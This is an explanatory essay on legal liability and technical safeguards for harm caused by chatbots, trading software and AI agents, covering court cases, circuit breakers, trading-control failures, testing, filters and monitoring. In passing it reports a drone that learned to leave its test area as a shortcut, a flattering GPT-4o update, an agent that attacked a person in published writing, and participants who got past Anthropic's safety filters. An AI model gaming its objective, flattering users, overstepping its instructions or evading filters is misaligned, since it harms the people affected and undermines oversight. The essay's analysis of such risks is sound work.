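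The leading chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become addicted to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that its app was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" within it. She also held that the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app, which was enough for a duty of care at that stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

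The law professor Eric Goldman objects, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that nobody can discuss the defects of such an app without discussing what it expresses. Tay, for example, had a command that made it repeat anything, which looks like a design defect. Its statement that the Holocaust "was made up" looks like expression, but the lack of a filter that would have stopped it is also a matter of design. The distinction between design and expression may still work for features such as age checks, which do not depend on what the chatbot says, although Goldman thinks the Constitution protects design choices too.

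Free speech was the defendants' broadest argument. According to the American Enterprise Institute, they cited many earlier cases in which courts had dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let the mother pursue Google as the maker of a component, because the app was allegedly built on its technology. Goldman fears that this would make anyone who supplies a language model strictly liable for whatever other companies build with it. That is probably an exaggeration, since the complaint alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app, but the decision does give suppliers reason to choose their customers carefully.

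Other courts now face the same questions. Several people have sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, one alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI responded that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later argued that ChatGPT can't be a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Florida's attorney general has brought a separate suit against the company and Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other claimants to copy that suit. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco that accuse OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

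Bills in Congress take opposite approaches to liability for AI. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. The RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers from some claims over mistakes by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers publish the tools' technical details. Neither seems to have become law.

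### Employees, agents and animals

The law already has rules for people who act through someone or something with a will of its own. An employer is liable for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. But the claimant must prove that the employee did something wrongful, which is awkward when a program takes the employee's place. A program can't be careless, because it has no duties, and it can't intend anything.

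In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts judge what an AI system does by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the people and companies who use it to those standards. Otherwise, a company could lower its legal risk by replacing a human agent with a program that has no state of mind to prove.

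A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called remarkable. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

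This approach works well for Tay. If a human employee had posted the same abuse from Microsoft's account, nobody would have asked whether the managers had foreseen the exact words. How it would apply to the flash crash is less clear, because Ayres and Balkin's standard requires only reasonable conduct, and a human broker who sold futures as a hedge on a client's instructions might have done nothing wrongful. The result also depends on whether the program is compared with humans or with other programs. If doctors miss three tumours in a hundred and a program misses one, the program easily meets a human standard, even if a competing program misses only one in a thousand.

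In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court applied a rule that does depend on someone's state of mind. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update part of its software properly, and most orders vanished from the order book. B2C2's program had a fallback price for such emergencies of 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency, which was about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's system, which was automatically closing other customers' positions, bought 309 ether at that price for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

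A contract may be void if one side made a basic mistake and the other side knew it. Because the two programs could not know anything, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or believed between writing the program and the trades. He had not expected anyone to trade at 10 bitcoin by mistake, so the court upheld the contracts and found that Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing them. Lord Mance, one of the five judges, disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

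Lord Mance's test is close to Ayres and Balkin's, and it seems better suited to emergent behaviour. Under the majority's rule, profits from strange situations are safer the less the programmer thought about those situations. The rule does make trades more certain, which matters to everyone who has since relied on them. However, the program in this case always gave the same output for the same input, and a programmer's beliefs would be an even worse guide to a program that learns.

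The law on animals offers another model, because owners often can't predict what their animals will do. Under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of a tiger pays for any injury it causes, but a dog's owner who was not at fault pays only if they knew that particular dog was dangerous. Under the rule for dogs, van der Goot would be liable for the bot's second threat but not its first. But all copies of a chatbot share the same tendencies, so a single well-publicised case of harm by one copy should count as notice to every operator.

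Cofone (2018), in *Servers and Waiters*, places AI systems on a scale between tools and people, with animals, children and corporations as possible comparisons. A system's position depends partly on how emergent its behaviour is, which also helps to determine how far other people should be liable for it. Unpredictability makes a particular accident harder to foresee, which is a reason to excuse the owner, but it also makes the system riskier to keep, which is a reason to increase the owner's liability. The law applies the second reason to tigers, and it is hard to see why a company that releases unpredictable software for profit should be less liable than a zoo.

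### Strict liability and insurance

The simplest rule for a claimant would be strict liability for whatever an AI system does, backed by compulsory insurance. Britain already has something similar for driverless cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a person injured by an insured car that was driving itself can claim from the car's insurer without showing that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. After paying the claim, the insurer may try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

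Such a rule would suit the Amsterdam bot and Tay, since each had an obvious operator to insure, although somebody would have to decide whether fright and insult count as losses. It would not help a court determine which of the firms in the flash crash caused an investor's loss. Karnow's proposal for insurance that pays without anyone finding the cause would avoid that problem, but the market's users would have to finance it jointly. Insurers would also find it difficult to set a price, because they have no past claims from which to estimate the risk of a new kind of accident, as they do with car accidents. If thousands of businesses rely on the same model, one fault could produce claims from all of them in the same week.

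In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey (2019) ask what a court should order once a claimant has won. They describe a drone that was supposed to stay inside a circle. Whenever it left during a test, someone carried it back, so the engineers taught it, without noticing, to fly out as a shortcut. If the owners of such a machine did nothing wrong, punishing them may not improve anyone's behaviour, so Lemley and Casey suggest that the law may need to focus less on guilt and more on compensation without fault.

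A penalty won't change how a machine acts unless its designers include the cost in what it optimises. Suppose a delivery robot saves $2 by taking a shortcut that has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 injury. The expected cost of the injury is $5, so a robot programmed to count injuries will go the long way round. If it is programmed to count only time and fuel, it will take the shortcut however heavily the courts fine its owner. Designers can include only the risks they have thought of. They have no figure to enter for harm that nobody foresaw, so the program can't avoid it, though a court can still make someone pay afterwards.

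The main objection to liability without fault is that it would discourage useful systems. Goldman considers it possible that lawsuits will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Suppose that a program for reading scans prevents $100 million of harm a year, causes $20 million through its errors, and earns its maker $10 million. If the maker has to pay for every error and can't raise its prices, it loses $10 million a year and withdraws the program, leaving patients $80 million worse off. If it can raise them, there should be a price that leaves everyone better off, because hospitals and patients gain far more from the program than its errors cost. The objection is therefore weak where customers pay for the benefits they get, and stronger where they don't, as with free software or a system that mostly benefits strangers.

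In a speech quoted by Stanciuc, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, dismissed the objection by comparing AI with a phone charger that explodes. She said nobody calls such a charger innovative. The comparison is fair for a product that is simply bad, but it doesn't cover one that saves many people and occasionally harms someone.

Vaccines are a better comparison. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits had driven several American manufacturers out of the market for the whooping cough vaccine, so liability can remove useful products. Congress responded in 1986 with a fund that compensates injured people regardless of fault, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Manufacturers stayed in the market and injured children still received money. A similar levy on AI services could compensate people for harm that even a careful developer would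 have missed. But the vaccine fund works most smoothly for injuries on a published list, which are presumed to be caused by the vaccine. People with any other injury have to prove the cause themselves, and so would the first victims of an emergent failure.

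## Limiting harm that cannot be predicted

Some software safeguards limit an outcome, such as the size of an order or a fall in price, whatever the cause. They work like a fuse, which cuts the current when too much flows, even if the electrician who fitted it did not foresee the fault.

In the 2018 column in Communications of the ACM, Calo suggested that designers of adaptive systems invest in simulation and similar tools for anticipating what a system will do, let outside researchers test released systems without fear of a lawsuit, and monitor products through the connection that firms keep to them. Calo did not think any of these would solve the problem completely. Financial markets have relied more on fixed limits and have the longest record of how well such limits work.

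### Limits on the price of a share

On 6 May 2010 American exchanges already had a rule for halting the whole market, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow, and the Dow fell by at most 9.2%. In June the SEC approved a circuit breaker for individual shares. Rooney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* says that if a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, all American exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes.

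This breaker tripped only after a trade had taken place at the extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could halt a share that nobody was dumping. From April 2013 the exchanges replaced it with "limit up-limit down", which blocks such trades in the first place, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The LULD Plan website gives the current figures. For a large company's share that is falling, the rule works like this:

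1. A central system averages the share's trades over the past five minutes to get a reference price. It updates this price only when the new average differs by at least 1%.
2. The system sets a band around the reference price, usually 5% either side. Most smaller companies' shares have a 10% band, and very cheap shares have wider ones.
3. Exchanges may not carry out trades outside the band.
4. If the lowest offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band, traders have 15 seconds to buy or cancel everything on offer at that price.
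5. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for at least five minutes, then tries to restart it with an auction.

In the 2010 flash crash, Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes. Today, with a reference price of $39.98, they could not trade below $37.98. The reference price follows the market down, so a share can still lose half its value, but it takes much longer. If every auction restarted a $40 share at the bottom of its previous price band, there would be 13 pauses, totalling at least 65 minutes, before anyone could sell it for less than $20.

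The SEC also tightened the market-wide circuit breaker. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops all trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first threshold would have tripped in the flash crash, and it tripped four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. On three of those days, shares ended lower than when the halt began. The breaker did not fail on those days, because the bad news was real and a breaker is only meant to give people time to think.

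Circuit breakers can make a fall in prices worse if their thresholds are too close together. In January 2016 China introduced one that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On its fourth day, prices reached the 7% threshold within about two minutes of trading resuming, probably because investors were hurrying to sell before the market shut. The regulator suspended the rule that night. The American thresholds are at least six percentage points apart, which gives investors less reason to rush.

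### More than a thousand halts in one day

Limit up-limit down had its hardest test on Monday 24 August 2015, during a worldwide sell-off. According to the SEC staff's summary, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index fund SPY was 7.8% below Friday's close by 9:35, five minutes after the market opened. Five minutes later it had risen above its opening price. Trading was halted 1,278 times that day, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

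Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments and trade like company shares. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs paused at least once. The funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved with it least, perhaps because investors in a hurry to leave the market sold those funds first. The usual depth of a fund's order book did not predict whether it would pause, but a sudden loss of depth that morning did.

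At the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016), Daniel Gray of the SEC staff said that more than half of the halts were repeats in the same security, and that more than half came while the market was recovering. He thought a likely cause was a rule at NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most ETFs. The rule limited how far the price could move in the auction that restarted trading.

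A hypothetical example shows how the two rules could interfere with each other. A fund holds shares worth $50, but panicked selling has pushed its price down to $35 and triggered a pause. If the auction can raise the price by only 5%, the fund restarts at $36.75. Buyers would pay more, so the price jumps to the top of its new 5% band, $38.59, and trading stops again. The fund needs four pauses, or at least 20 minutes, to get back to $50, even though everyone can see what it is worth. One real fund paused 11 times that day, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017).

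Each rule was reasonable by itself, but together they held prices down, which nobody had wanted. The two booksellers' rules had similarly combined to push a price up. Safeguards are also parts of the system, and they can interact in unplanned ways.

The market-wide breaker, which trips when the official S&P 500 index falls 7%, did not trip because the index was still using Friday's closing prices for companies that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. The index therefore showed a fall of only 5.2%. A 15-minute halt might well have done more harm than good, since prices were already recovering by 9:40.

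Halts may also disrupt related markets. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a set price, and dealers rely on an ETF's price to value options on it. Cornerstone, a consulting firm working for the SEC, found that options on the halted funds went longer without firm offers to buy or sell, even not counting the halts themselves. But the study was exploratory, and whatever disrupted a fund's price could have disrupted its options too, even without a halt.

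The exchanges fixed part of the problem. Previously, if the listing exchange had not reopened a share within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it without an agreed price. *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017) requires the other exchanges to wait for the listing exchange unless it has a technical fault. Financial Advisor reported that Arca also proposed wider limits for its auctions.

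It is harder to say whether limit up-limit down works better than the simple breaker it replaced. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that pauses became rarer for large companies' shares and more common for others. They found no drop in the number of clearly mistaken trades that exchanges had to cancel. This is disappointing for a rule meant to prevent bad trades, but the study compared the rule with another safeguard, so it does not show that markets would be as safe without any.

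### Checks inside the trading firm

A firm can also stop a bad order before it reaches an exchange. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with access to an exchange to maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks (WilmerHale, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*).

The first case under the rule concerned Knight Capital, a large American broker. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had left an unused function in its order-routing software and broken it in 2005 by moving some code. A faulty update in late July 2012 brought the function back into use. The function could not detect that an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. On 1 August, Knight's software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty.

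This was an ordinary bug rather than emergent behaviour, but Knight could have caught it without knowing about it in advance, by comparing the orders leaving its router with the orders going in and stopping when the two no longer matched. It had no such check. Its systems had also sent staff 97 automated emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The SEC criticised Knight for reviewing its controls mainly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, rather than asking what might malfunction.

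Citigroup had more controls, and many of them worked. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, records that on 2 May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket of 349 shares as entered | $444 billion |
| Left after limits that traders can't override | $196 billion |
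| Left after the trading system blocked seven orders | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after entering the order | $1.4 billion |

The controls that relied on a person's attention did worst. The trader saw a pop-up box with 711 warnings, only the first 18 lines of which were visible without scrolling, and overrode every warning that could be overridden. A second box showed the $196 billion total, and the trader clicked "OK". It was a bank holiday, and the desk covering for the usual monitoring team did not pass on 284 alerts. Another team raised the problem by email about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

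Some fixed limits were also too loose. Citigroup allowed orders of up to $2 billion for each stock in a basket, but the average in this one was about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders could pass. A limit on the whole basket would have stopped all of them. The London desk had no such limit, although the equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013.

The selling program helped limit the damage because it spread its orders over the day, which gave the trader time to notice. Even so, a broad European index fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined it another £33,880,000. The Prudential Regulation Authority had foreseen this kind of failure and said it had repeatedly told the firm to strengthen its trading controls, but its warnings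 did not prevent the failure.

### AI agents as traders

Regulators now worry that AI agents will make sudden crashes more likely. In 2025 the Bank of England warned that trading bots might converge on similar strategies, or learn that volatile markets are profitable and deliberately increase volatility (Gizmodo). That October Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's financial policy committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was planning to simulate herding by AI agents (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all reacted the same way to the same signal (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger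 market meltdowns*, 2026).

Hall was describing the present and Breeden a possible future, so the two statements are compatible. The experimental evidence is mixed. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared large language models with simple programs that learn by trial and error in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*. The simple programs coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run, in which people rush to withdraw their money because others are doing so. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. That variation counts somewhat against Breeden's fear of identical agents, at least for language models, although a simulated run is much simpler than a day's trading.

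The Bank is also researching "kill switches" that would shut AI systems off, according to OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A switch would have suited Knight, which had one runaway program. Shutting off many firms' agents at once is riskier because it would remove their offers to buy as well as their offers to sell, and a lack of buyers caused much of the damage in 2010. Adrian (2026), of the International Monetary Fund, adds that kill switches and circuit breakers may be less effective in private or fragmented markets, where AI could speed up trading.

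Exchanges still halt trading regularly. Trading in South Korea stopped twice during a sell-off of AI and technology shares in June 2026, but The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul* describes investors taking profits, not a runaway program.

### Testing a model before release

Price bands have no equivalent for a chatbot's replies, so AI developers rely more on testing. Calo gave the University of Michigan's mock city for driverless cars as an example of simulation. Car developers now simulate billions of miles of driving, and the Bank's work on herding applies simulation to markets. Developers test AI agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment where they can see whether an agent cheats or exceeds its instructions.

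Tests limit harm only if a bad result can stop a release, and even thousands of tests can miss a rare failure. In 2025 OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o update although some of the company's testers had doubts. OpenAI had chosen the tests and interpreted the results itself.

Calo's proposal to protect outside researchers would help with that but has made slower progress. Several AI companies now pay people who report security flaws. Yet in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues still had to ask companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. Even when a company welcomes outside researchers, they achieve little if it can ignore their findings, as the repeated warnings to Citigroup show.

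### Limits on a system in use

Developers can also release a system gradually, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the full one in November. The main benefit is time to react. For example, a fully released chatbot might have a million conversations a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful. If the company notices the problem after ten harmful conversations and needs a day to fix it, another 100 will occur that day, for a total of 110. If only 1% of users have access, the company takes longer to notice the problem, but the total is about 11.

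The company still has to recognise the harm when it appears. OpenAI first tried the GPT-4o update on a small share of users and learned that they liked it, but the update's fault was that it tried too hard to please them. A quiet trial may also fail to attract hostile users like those who turned up as soon as Tay became news.

Filters check what goes into a model or comes out of it. A good filter can stop most attacks, but some determined people will find ways past it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that its filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%, with only a slight increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Anthropic then ran a public challenge, and within a week four of the 339 participants had got past all eight levels.

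It is often easier to limit what an agent can do than what it can write. The Random Darknet Shopper had a budget of $100 a week, so it could never lose more than that in a week, whatever it bought. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could have let it write articles but required approval before it published them. Calo hoped that machines would one day check with a person before seizing an unexpected opportunity, and many agents can now do so. But a person who has to approve hundreds of routine steps may treat the requests as the Citigroup trader treated the 711 warnings. Approval works better for a few serious actions, such as publishing or spending money, with fixed limits on the rest.

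### Monitoring, rollback and incident reports

Calo's third proposal is now the most routine of the three, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can record every conversation. Calo acknowledged that such a connection is also "problematic", and users may reasonably dislike the surveillance. Records are useful only if somebody reads them in time, as Knight's 97 emails show.

Once a company notices a problem, it can often restore an earlier version of its software, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but that doesn't undo what the software has already done. Stock exchanges can cancel trades because they keep a central record of them, but nobody can make people forget a libel. If a developer lets people download a model, it can't recall the copies.

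Incident reports can at least warn other companies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires leading developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so Tay's abusive tweets or the article about Shambaugh would almost certainly not count. Public databases accept smaller incidents but rely heavily on news coverage. The OECD's monitor, for example, has an entry for Breeden's speech, although nothing had yet gone wrong. These databases can alert developers to kinds of failure they had not considered, but can't show how often those failures happen, because reporters rarely write about systems that worked.
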